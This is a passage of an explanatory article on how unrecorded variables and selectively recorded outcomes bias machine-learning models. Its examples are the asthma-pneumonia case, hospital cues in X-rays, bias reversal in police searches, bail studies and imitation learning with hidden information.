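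Recording Z may not be enough to remove the bias. When Z had a wave-shaped effect in the simulations but the model allowed only a straight line, the bias in the image effect grew with more data, because the network became better at inferring the rest of Z's effect from the images. When Z was recorded with random errors, the method removed only part of the bias, and more data did not help. The method cannot be used if nobody recorded Z.

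### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Gregory Cooper and colleagues published a comparison of the methods in 1997. Neural networks were the most accurate, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients, and Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

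Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, patients with asthma probably also noticed breathing trouble earlier and so reached a doctor sooner. The inputs included asthma but not the treatment patients received or how long they took to reach a doctor.

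With invented numbers, suppose that without intensive care 15% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients die. Intensive care lowers the risk by 8 points, and 95% of patients with asthma receive it but only 5% of the others. The recorded death rates are then:

With asthma: 15 − 0.95 × 8 = 7.4%

Without asthma: 10 − 0.05 × 8 = 9.6%

A model without the treatment variable estimates that asthma lowers the risk by 2.2 points, although asthma actually raises it by 5. The difference of 7.2 points is the effect of treatment (8 points) multiplied by the gap in treatment rates between patients with and without asthma (0.9).

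The 7.4% is an accurate forecast as long as hospitals keep treating these patients the same way. It becomes dangerous if a hospital uses it to decide whom to send home, because the relevant risk is then 15%. The missing variable is a decision that doctors made because of the input, so this is also an example of the intervention effects that Guerdan and colleagues describe. Recording the treatment would help only if some patients with asthma had gone without it. If all of them had received intensive care, the data would not show what happens to them at home.

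Caruana and colleagues say the researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the dangerous rule because the simpler system had, although people often retell the story as one about a network that learned it. Logistic regression had learned the rule too, but there the researchers could correct it by changing a single weight. They could also have corrected the networks, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs (although wheezing was an input in at least one of the datasets and might have served as a proxy). But they could not find out which other patterns of this kind the networks contained. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home.

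Caruana and colleagues later analysed 14,199 of the project's patients, 1,542 of whom had died. Their model adds up a separate curve for each input and a term for each of a few pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843 on the same data. Asthma again appeared to protect patients. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive treatment, but they did not have the data to confirm it.

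### Hospitals and scanners

Asthma had its own column in the data, whereas the machine that took an X-ray and the hospital that stored it leave traces within the image. A network can use either kind of trace to help predict how ill the patient is likely to be.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, so staff had X-rayed them at the bedside with portable machines. The labelling at Mount Sinai was also more liberal and included cases where a radiologist had mentioned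 pneumonia only as a possibility.

The team trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the team divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

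The team then trained a network to detect pneumonia on images from both hospitals. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any image, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. At the Indiana hospitals the network reached 0.815, which is no worse than its performance within either training hospital, though people often cite it as a fall from 0.931. The combined figure was so high mainly because the network could improve its score by recognising which hospital an image came from.

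A second experiment is better evidence that the hospital cue also does harm. The team kept the overall rate of pneumonia in the training sets at 5% but varied the rate at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the training hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The fall is less certain than the rise because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

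Using data from a single hospital does not avoid the problem. Mount Sinai used machines from different manufacturers on its wards and in its emergency department, and a network identified where each of 6,254 images came from without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could use differences between the machines to help predict it. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* that networks for detecting COVID-19 were accurate on X-rays from the sources they had trained on but poor on others. Differences between machines may also explain this gap.

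In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues tried to measure how much of a network's performance came from such clues. They ran 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture, through a network trained on everyday photographs and fitted simple classifiers to its features. These classifiers identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

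The team then built test sets in which certain variables no longer predicted fractures. To do this, they paired X-rays that showed fractures with X-rays without fractures from patients who were similar in those variables.

| Variables made similar | AUC for fracture |
| --- | --- |
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
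| All patient and hospital variables, including scanner, department and urgency of the order | 0.52 |

The last figure is no better than chance, so almost all of the classifier's predictive power came from who the patients were and how the hospital had handled them. A model that used only the hospital variables reached 0.89.

Other networks do detect the fracture itself. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip-fracture network by William Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching, although they had fewer variables to match on. The first classifier may have depended so heavily on the other clues because it used features from everyday photographs and was trained on only 572 fractures.

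A doctor who uses a network of the first kind may also count the same evidence twice. For example, a doctor who knows that an elderly patient has had a fall may treat a high score as independent confirmation, when the score partly reflects those same facts. In a simulation, combining the score with the patient's other data as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from all the data together. The loss is small, but the simulation used a simple formula and did not test real doctors.

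### The timing of laboratory tests

Medical records often omit the doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks, but the time of a test can reveal it. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. They compared how well a test's result and its timing each predicted whether the patient was alive three years later. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's last test of the same kind.

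An abnormal white blood cell count normally suggests illness. Yet patients with a normal count at 4 am were less likely to be alive three years later (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%) count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. The gap was even larger for repeated tests. Survival was 78.9% when the result was normal and the previous test was less than a day earlier, but above 95% when the result was abnormal and the previous test was at least a year earlier.

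Either the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68%). Whether a test was ordered at all was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Timing therefore contains information that a network could use, but the models were deliberately simple and used one kind of test at a time, so the 68% does not measure how heavily a network with a patient's whole record would rely on it.

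Agniel and colleagues object to treating such effects as noise, because these effects can improve a forecast. But a model that uses them depends on local routine. If another hospital takes blood from every patient at 4 am for the morning rounds, a test at that hour is not a sign of danger there. Researchers can also mistake such routines for biology. Records from critically ill patients seemed to show a daily rhythm in blood sugar, but *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that later work traced at least part of it to more frequent tests on sicker patients.

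### What remains possible when nobody recorded the variable

In a sensitivity analysis, analysts calculate how strong a missing variable would have to be to change a conclusion. In the pneumonia example, the bias is the effect of the unrecorded treatment multiplied by the difference between the two groups in the share of patients treated. Suppose an analyst without treatment records assumes that treatment changes the risk of death by at most 8 percentage points and that the shares treated differ by at most 90 percentage points. The bias is then at most 7.2 points in either direction. The learned effect of asthma was −2.2 points, so the true effect lies between −9.4 and +5.0 points, and the analyst cannot conclude that asthma protects anyone.

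The answer depends on those limits, and the data cannot show which limits are right. An analyst who assumed at most 4 points and a difference of 50 percentage points would get a range from −4.2 to −0.2 and wrongly conclude that asthma is protective.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) applies the same idea to a fairness criterion. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group and everything caused by group membership had changed accordingly. Checking this requires a diagram of what causes what, and usually the assumption that no unmeasured variable influences two variables in it. The method instead assumes a chosen amount of unmeasured confounding and computes the worst resulting change in fairness. Even with high confounding, predictors built to be counterfactually fair lost less fairness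 than predictors that used every input, or every input except the group attribute. The analyst must still know the rest of the causal structure. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes this knowledge as an assumption behind all the causal fairness criteria in the literature.

Data from several sites can expose a missing variable if its relationship to the inputs differs from site to site. Suppose a second hospital gives intensive care to half of its pneumonia patients, whether or not they have asthma. Its death rates are 11% with asthma and 6% without, so a model trained there learns the correct effect of asthma, an increase of 5 percentage points. The contradiction between the two hospitals would alert the analyst. Pooling their data without comparing them could hide the contradiction, and could also lead a network to learn which hospital each patient came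 from, as in the study by Zech and colleagues.

This approach assumes that the true effect is the same everywhere and that the misleading one is not. If every hospital sends patients with asthma to intensive care, the misleading effect is also the same everywhere and passes the test. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network might learn to recognise the tube and perform well at every hospital, but miss the patients who have not yet been treated.

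Sometimes a recorded intermediate step can replace the missing variable. *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (Gowda, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease that affects an image only through a measured biological marker, while something unmeasured influences both the disease and the image. The marker can be used to calculate how to resample the training data so that the unmeasured influence no longer links disease and image. This requires the causal diagram to be right. The calculation gives the wrong result if the disease also changes the image without acting through the marker, or if the unmeasured variable affects the marker directly.

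Expert review requires a model whose effects people can inspect one at a time, but it doesn't require a second dataset. Doctors could see the asthma curve in the model by Caruana and colleagues and knew that it went in the wrong direction. They would probably have missed a misleading effect that looked medically plausible. Image models are harder to review because they have no separate curve for a variable such as the scanner. Zech and colleagues discovered only after looking through the images by hand that the emergency department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed.

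Knowing that a learned effect is wrong also doesn't tell us the correct one. Caruana and colleagues propose deleting the asthma curve or having an expert redraw it. In the invented example, deleting it would change the effect from −2.2 points to zero, and a patient with asthma would still appear 5 points safer at home than they are. To redraw it correctly, the expert would have to get the 5-point figure from another source.

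## When outcomes are recorded only for the people someone selected

The pneumonia researchers knew which patients had died, whatever treatment the hospital had chosen. A bank has no such record for the applicants it turned down, because people who never received a loan can't repay it or default on it. Its repayment records are selective labels, like the support-desk company's performance reviews, which covered only the people it hired. The same gap arises when a judge keeps a defendant in jail or a police officer lets a pedestrian go without a search. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, helped formalise the problem.

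The gap matters most when the person who decided knew something that is not in the data. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files. Half of them impress the loan officer in a meeting, and 90% of that half would repay, compared with 60% of the other half. The officer lends only to the first half and keeps no record of the meetings. A network trained on the bank's loans learns a repayment rate of 90% for this kind of file, although the rate among all 100 applicants is 75%. If the bank then drops the meetings and lends to everyone with such a file, its default rate on these loans rises from 10% to 25%.

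The network learns E[Y|X, S = 1], where S = 1 marks the selected cases, but the bank needs E[Y|X]. The two differ if the officer selects cases using an unobserved variable, U, that helps predict the outcome.

Often more than one person determines whose outcomes are recorded. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes bail cases, where a judge may set an amount of money and the defendant then either pays it or doesn't. The recorded outcomes therefore depend partly on who could afford bail. Loan applicants also select themselves, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that they probably use private information when they decide whether to accept a loan's terms.

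### How prejudiced searches can lower a group's scores

It seems obvious that a network trained on prejudiced selections must inherit the prejudice. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, prove that the opposite can happen. Their main example is a police officer who decides which pedestrians to search for contraband. The officer sees the recorded details X, the person's race A (1 for Black pedestrians, 0 for White pedestrians) and unrecorded behaviour U. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer, each search costs c, and a prejudiced officer gets an additional payoff τ from searching a Black pedestrian. The officer therefore searches whenever

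E[Y|X,U,A] ≥ c − τA

When τ is larger, the officer needs less suspicion to search a Black pedestrian. This parameter can represent dislike or a mistaken belief that has the same effect.

To see what a network learns from these searches, suppose everyone's recorded details are the same except for race. In both groups, people's probabilities of carrying contraband are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only the officer can judge them. The search threshold is 0.5 for White pedestrians and 0.5 − τ for Black pedestrians. The table shows the results for Black pedestrians. Its first row also applies to White pedestrians at every level of prejudice.

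| τ | Threshold | Share searched | Share of searches that find contraband | Share of all pedestrians searched and found with contraband |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A network trained only on searched people, with contraband as the label, learns the average risk among the people searched in each group. Unprejudiced officers search only people whose risk is above 0.5, and these people have an average risk of 0.75. Prejudiced officers also search Black pedestrians with a lower risk, which reduces the average for that group. When τ is 0.3, they search Black pedestrians whose risk is above 0.2, so the network gives Black pedestrians a score of 0.60 and White pedestrians 0.75, although both groups have a true average of 0.50. If the police then searched everyone with a score above 0.7, they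 would search all the White pedestrians and none of the Black ones. Rambachan and Roth call this effect bias reversal.

A network trained on other labels from the same stops inherits the prejudice. If the label is whether the officer searched the person, the network learns the values in the third column, and the score for Black pedestrians rises from 0.50 to 1 as τ increases. This is the earlier theorem about models that predict a biased decision. A developer might also keep everyone in the data and record "no contraband" for those who weren't searched, which Rambachan and Roth say is common in certain medical applications. The network then learns the values in the last column, where Black pedestrians score 0.48 and White pedestrians 0.375 when τ is 0.3.

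The proof of bias reversal is short. Let μ be the average risk of people with the same recorded details and race, and let V be the amount by which one person's risk differs from that average because of U. The officer searches if V is at least c − τA − μ, so the network learns

E[Y|X, A, S = 1] = μ + E[V | V ≥ c − τA − μ]

A larger τ lowers the cut-off for Black pedestrians and has no effect for White pedestrians. The additional Black pedestrians searched have lower values of V than those already searched, so the average V of the searched group falls or stays the same. If the officer knew nothing beyond the recorded data, V would be zero and the learned score would equal μ at any level of prejudice, as long as the officer searched somebody. The reversal therefore depends on both the unobserved variable and the prejudice.

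Rambachan and Roth argue that if a search rule trained on prejudiced data is unfair to Black pedestrians, a rule trained on unprejudiced data would be at least as unfair, because it would search more Black pedestrians and treat White pedestrians the same. This does not make the scores learned from prejudiced data fair, and Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether they are.

### The same result in hiring

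Prejudice in hiring produces fewer labels for the disadvantaged group and prejudice in policing produces more, but both shift the scores in that group's favour. Suppose applicants' chances of doing well in a job are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a manager who can judge those chances hires applicants above 0.8 from one group and above 0.5 from the other. The people hired from the first group will do well 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the second. A network trained on employees' performance would therefore give higher scores to the group that the manager held to the higher threshold.

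The scores for that group also become less accurate. Its true average is 0.50, and the scores overestimate it by 0.40 with prejudice, compared with 0.25 without. In the police example, prejudice shrinks the error. A company that trusted the scores would be disappointed by many of the people it hired from the disadvantaged group. It would also have outcomes for only 20% of that group's applicants instead of 50%, so a real network's scores would vary more from one training sample to another.

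By the same logic, favouring a group in selection can lead the network to rank it lower later. If the manager accepted applicants from one group at 0.4 or above, the employees from that group would do well 70% of the time, and the network would rank the group below the other. Rambachan and Roth note that an algorithm trained on the results of affirmative action could inherit bias in this sense.

### Assumptions and a test on New York police stops

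The proof concerns the best possible predictor under squared loss, trained on unlimited data without any correction for selection. It also assumes the outcome is recorded correctly. If officers plant evidence on some people or ignore what they find on others, the data also has label bias, and the result no longer follows.

The result also requires prejudice to take the form of a lower threshold for searching. If officers read one group's behaviour less well, the people they search from that group will be closer to its average, which lowers the group's learned score even if the officers have no prejudice. The result still holds if officers make random errors in judgement, as long as those errors are unrelated to U and the outcome and follow a suitable distribution, such as the normal distribution.

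Leaving race out of the inputs makes no difference if the other inputs reveal it completely. If they reveal it only partly, the gap between the groups' average scores can move in either direction. For example, the additional Black pedestrians whom prejudiced officers search may have recorded details more typical of White pedestrians. Their low hit rate then reduces the score for those details, and most of the people who benefit are White.

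Rambachan and Roth tested their results on records from Stop, Question and Frisk, a programme under which New York police stopped people in the street. The records cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They analysed stops of Black and non-Hispanic White people. The model's inputs were race, age, sex, build, time and place. The officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object, served as the unobserved variable.

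They took only the stops that had led to a search and split them into two halves. On the first half, they fitted a logistic regression that used every available variable, including the stated reason, to predict whether a search would find contraband. In the second half, they treated people whose predicted risk fell below a threshold as if nobody had searched them. To simulate more prejudice, they lowered the threshold for Black people and raised it for White people, always keeping half of the searches. Black people made up 80% to 95% of the searches they kept, depending on the thresholds.

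As the simulated prejudice grew, a model trained to predict contraband among the remaining searches placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. Models trained to predict a search, or a search that found contraband, placed more Black people there. This agrees with the theory and shows that the effect can appear with real features and limited data.

The researchers created the bias in the experiment themselves and gave it the form their theory assumes, so the result is not evidence about prejudice among New York's police. Their starting data also included only people whom officers had actually searched. The stricter threshold for White people probably caused part of the shift by raising their learned scores, which stay constant in the theorem. None of the models was a deep network, but fitting the same searches more closely would not correct for how people were selected.

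### Comparing a model with judges

Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a model would make better decisions than people. In bail cases, judges choose whether to release defendants before trial, and those released may fail to appear in court or commit a crime. If a model recommends releasing someone the judge jailed, nobody can check whether that person would have done either. Comparing the model with judges only on released defendants would be unfair to the judges, who may have jailed others for good reasons missing from the files.

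Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, avoids this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Say the court assigns cases at random, and two judges each get 1,000. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 140 miss theirs. An analyst takes the 900 people the lenient judge released and simulates jailing the 100 with the highest risk scores from the model. If 60 of those 100 had missed court, that leaves 120 people who missed court among the other 800.

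The strict judge and the simulated rule now both release 80% of defendants, but failures make up 14% of all cases under the judge and 12% under the rule. The analyst did not have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge had released everyone whose outcome was needed for the calculation. Unobserved variables do not bias this comparison, because random assignment makes the two sets of defendants comparable in everything, including traits missing from the files.

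However, this test evaluates the lenient judge's decisions combined with the model's. The judge's 100 detentions stay in place even if the model would have released some of those people. The method also cannot test a release rate higher than that of the most lenient judge. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic method and treats judge assignment as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects whether an outcome is recorded but not what the defendant would do. It uses variation in judge assignment to train a model, whereas earlier work had mostly used it to evaluate one.

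### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study of this kind. In one simulation, its algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without increasing the number of people jailed, or reduced that number by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the 2017 working paper, reports that the 24.7% reduction in "crime" refers to failures to appear in court, and that the reduction for other crimes was 11.1%. The researchers used more than 500,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and trained the model to predict failure to appear, which the digest describes as the only legal basis for these decisions in the city's non-felony cases.

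The simulation ranks all defendants by predicted risk and jails the riskiest. It therefore releases some people whom judges jailed, and has to estimate how many of them would have missed court. For example, it might jail 100 defendants whom judges released, 50 of whom missed court, and release 100 whom judges jailed. Among released defendants with files similar to those of the jailed group, 10% missed court. If the jailed group would have behaved the same way, the swap prevents 50 missed appearances and adds 10. But if judges jailed them because of a well-founded suspicion that is not in the files, and half would have missed court, the swap adds 50 missed appearances, as many as it prevents.

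Kleinberg and colleagues used several strategies to deal with this, including the near-random assignment of cases to judges, and still found large potential gains. Contraction needs only the first half of the swap, where the outcomes are known, so this objection applies less to it than to the headline figures.

Judges released about half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. According to the digest, this group failed to appear about 3.6 times as often as the whole study population and was re-arrested about 2.4 times as often. These rates can come only from the defendants the judges released, so they don't show how the other half would have behaved. But if the judges had been using good private information to pick the safe ones, the rates should have been much lower.

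### Goals that the label leaves out

A judge who departs from the model's ranking may have judged the risk of flight correctly but cared more about violence, or about the effect of jail on a defendant's family. A comparison based only on flight risk ignores these other aims, and researchers call the resulting error omitted payoff bias.

Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of these other goals. In their simulation, all categories of crime fell, including violent crime. The model did not use race, and they also tested a rule that kept Black and Hispanic people from making up a larger share of those jailed than of all defendants. The Bureau of Justice Assistance reports that failures to appear were 23.0% lower than under the judges' decisions with this rule and 24.7% lower without it, so the rule only slightly reduced the improvement on the study's own measure. However, these checks cover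 only goals that can be measured with the data, and they can't show whether jailing a particular person was worth the harm to them.

Ashesh Rambachan later studied 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that the decisions of at least 32% of judges were inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, the standard economic account of choosing the best option given one's goals and beliefs. This makes it harder to attribute every disagreement between a judge and the model to goals that the model ignores. Rambachan stresses that more accurate predictions of who returns to court would not necessarily be better, since that depends on what the justice system is for.

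Differences in leniency between judges can also help to measure discrimination. Comparing release rates by race may mislead if average risk differs between the groups, but the average risk of all defendants in each group is unknown because some are in jail. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimate these averages from judges who release different shares of their defendants.

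Suppose risk is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each judge releases everyone whose risk is below that judge's cutoff. A judge who releases 60% of defendants sees misconduct in 30% of those released, and one who releases 80% sees it in 40%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everybody gives 50%, the true average. The estimate depends on how the line continues beyond the most lenient judge, and nobody can observe that.

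Arnold and colleagues conclude that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between White and Black defendants in New York City came from the disparate impact of judges' decisions, and the rest from differences in risk. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker uses race as a clue to risk. Real judges may therefore not fit the simple form of prejudice that Rambachan and Roth's theorem assumes, so a developer cannot count on bias reversal in bail data.

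### Unfairness that a fairness adjustment misses

Developers often try to make a model fair by equalising its error rates between groups. If outcomes are recorded only for selected people, developers can calculate those rates only for them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls relying on these rates the naive approach.

Suppose a bank has two groups of applicants, each with 500 people who would repay a loan. In group 1, 400 of them have a strong file and 100 have a weak one, and the bank lent to all of them. In group 2, 250 have a strong file and 250 have a weak one, but the bank lent to only 80% of those with strong files and 20% of those with weak files. Its records for group 2 therefore contain 200 good borrowers with strong files and 50 with weak ones.

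A new model approves everyone with a strong file. In the bank's records, it accepts 400 of 500 good borrowers in group 1 and 200 of 250 in group 2. Both rates are 80%, so an auditor using these records would find nothing to correct. But among all applicants who would repay, the model accepts 80% in group 1 and only 50% in group 2. This gap doesn't appear in the records because the earlier lender had already turned away most of the group 2 applicants whom the new model wrongly rejects.

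In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018), Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou proved that, under certain conditions, a model adjusted to be fair on censored data remains unfair in the full population to the same groups that the earlier decisions harmed. This is compatible with bias reversal because Rambachan and Roth ask how an unadjusted model's scores change as the human decisions become more prejudiced, whereas Kallus and Zhou ask whether an adjustment made on the censored sample still works outside it.

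Weighting can correct the audit if the bank chose borrowers only by their group and the strength of their file. Each borrower counts as one divided by the chance that the bank would have selected someone from the same group with an equally strong file. The 200 good borrowers with strong files in group 2 count as 200/0.8 = 250, and the 50 with weak files as 50/0.2 = 250, which restores the true figure of 50%. The weights would be wrong if loan officers had also relied on their impressions of applicants, because good borrowers with weak files would then have had a better than 20% chance of being selected.

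*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* describes using a second model to predict the missing outcomes for rejected applicants, then checking fairness on the completed data. This check covers everyone, but if the second model learned only from accepted applicants, its predictions for rejected ones may contain the same error as the original scores.

### Cases in which nobody ever sees the outcome

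Weighting fails completely if the bank never lent to anyone in group 2 with a weak file. These people had zero chance of selection, so the records contain none of them to weight. An audit of the records would even find that the new model accepts every good borrower in group 2, because all the group 2 borrowers on record have strong files.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that this situation is common. Standard corrections for a skewed sample require every kind of case to have some chance of a recorded outcome, a condition called positivity. Experts violate it in exactly the cases they find easy. For example, someone arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release, so no data exist on how such defendants would behave if released before trial. A model still scores them by extrapolating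 from people unlike them.

The proposed remedy is to learn from the experts where they agree. The researchers first train a model to predict the human decision, which is recorded for every case. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of selection, they assume the experts' unanimous judgement is correct and add the case to the training data with the label that judgement implies. They can then weight the remaining cases in the usual way.

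They tried this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The full dataset contains 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children from 2010 to 2014, with over 800 variables for each. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate. The label was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within 730 days, and it was available only for investigated cases.

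On the real data, the added cases made no difference to overall performance, probably because there were few calls that workers were almost certain to dismiss. The model trained on investigated cases already gave those calls fairly low scores. In a second test, the researchers changed the data so that workers investigated only the clearest cases and were always right to dismiss the others. A model trained only on the investigated cases then performed badly on the dismissed ones, and the added cases corrected this. Testing that model only on cases with recorded outcomes did not reveal the problem.

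That second test shows how large the hidden error can be, but it cannot show that real experts are right, because the researchers designed the test so that the experts were right. If call workers always dismiss reports about wealthy families, the method will label the children in those families as safe. In effect, it records "no contraband" for people nobody searched, but only where the experts agree. Rambachan and Roth prove that doing this for everyone who wasn't searched passes prejudice on to the model. The method also doesn't correct for unobserved variables that lead workers to treat similar files differently.

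A follow-up, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), simulated experts who share a bias and measured, among other things, how often the models correctly gave women a negative prediction. Combining expert decisions with observed outcomes performed best in all its simulations except what the paper calls the method's failure mode. Developers would need evidence from outside the data to know whether they are in that failure mode. The original paper suggests the more cautious step of comparing the two models on cases that experts confidently dismiss. If the outcome model gives these cases high scores, either it or the experts must be wrong.

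### Bounds and random selection

Without such assumptions, an analyst can still calculate a range. If a bank lent to 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 repaid, the share of all applicants who would repay is between 54% (if none of the rejected applicants would) and 94% (if all of them would). If the analyst assumes that rejected applicants would repay at no more than the accepted applicants' rate of 90% and no less than half that rate, the range narrows to between 72% and 90%.

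*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* develops this approach for predictive algorithms in general. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness. It obtains only partial answers, and only for specific loss functions, when the decision-maker saw information that is missing from the data. Exact answers require both positivity and the assumption that selection is independent of the outcome given the recorded data.

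An institution can make both conditions true by selecting some cases at random. Suppose the bank rejects 40,000 applicants a year and then approves 2% of them by lottery. It gets 800 new outcomes, each representing 50 rejected applicants. If 480 of the 800 repay, the estimated repayment rate among rejected applicants is 60%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Unobserved variables, such as the impression an applicant made in a meeting, cannot distort this estimate because they don't affect who is chosen in the lottery. The margin is wider for small groups. If only 100 of the borrowers chosen by lottery belong to group 2, the margin for that group is about 10 points.

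The lottery in this example leads to 320 defaults, but a bank can weigh those losses against the profit from good borrowers it used to reject. With a lottery, the hotline would investigate some families whom workers would have left alone, but it might also find children in danger. It is much harder to defend releasing defendants whom every judge considers dangerous, or searching pedestrians without any suspicion. A court could limit the lottery to borderline defendants, but it would still have no outcomes for the people whom every judge jails.

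## Learning from people who knew more than the model is shown

The bank could use imitation learning, training a network to copy the loan officer's decisions rather than predict repayment. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, uses the person's action as the label. Developers train cars and robots this way, and language models learn by continuing text that people wrote. A problem arises when the person acted on information missing from the recording. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears car horns, while the learner has only video.

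### The average of two good actions

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the middle of a road. The radio tells drivers which side is clear, which is the left in 60% of cases and the right in 40%, and they steer 10 degrees towards it. The camera doesn't show which side is clear, so all the recordings look the same to the network. If steering to the left counts as negative, the prediction with the lowest squared loss is

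0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2 degrees

The network steers almost straight into the tree, which no driver ever did. Its average squared error is 96. Always steering 10 degrees left would be safe in 60% of cases, but would have a higher average squared error of 160.

A network that outputs probabilities would learn to go left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time. If it picks its actions at random with these probabilities, it chooses the clear side in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. In general, the imitator learns the person's behaviour averaged over the unobserved variable:

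P(action | X) = Σ P(U = u | X) × P(action | X, U = u)

More recordings do not change this average. According to *RAIL* (2026), a learner can match its teacher exactly if, given the learner's inputs, the teacher's additional information has no further effect on the teacher's action. A radio that played only music would meet this condition. When the condition fails, small errors can build up, because one wrong turn takes the learner into situations the teacher never demonstrated.

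### A test with enlarged pictures

In one test, the teachers were AI models, so the researchers knew exactly what extra information each one had. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, studied models that answer questions about small details in large pictures. The teacher is a copy of the model that receives an enlarged view of the relevant detail, while the student receives the whole picture. The detail typically fills 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's.

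As with squared loss, training cannot remove the part of the error that comes from missing information. The best student therefore gives each answer the teacher's average probability for it across the cases the student cannot tell apart. Because the teacher answers confidently whatever the missing information is, the student learns to answer confidently too, but it cannot learn which answer is correct in each case.

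The results fit this account. Four published student models of this kind answered yes to false statements about a picture 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the model they started from. They also declined to answer far less often when the researchers masked the evidence. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, but the students used it on only 7% to 59% of questions. Their teacher already had the enlarged view, so it never demonstrated zooming.

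Imitation still improved accuracy overall. One of these methods averaged 76.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 71.7% for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the same data. When Dai and colleagues also trained a student to zoom in for itself, the average rose to 82.2%. Zooming in works because the student's own picture contains the missing detail. It would not recover the radio message, which the driving video doesn't contain.

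### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

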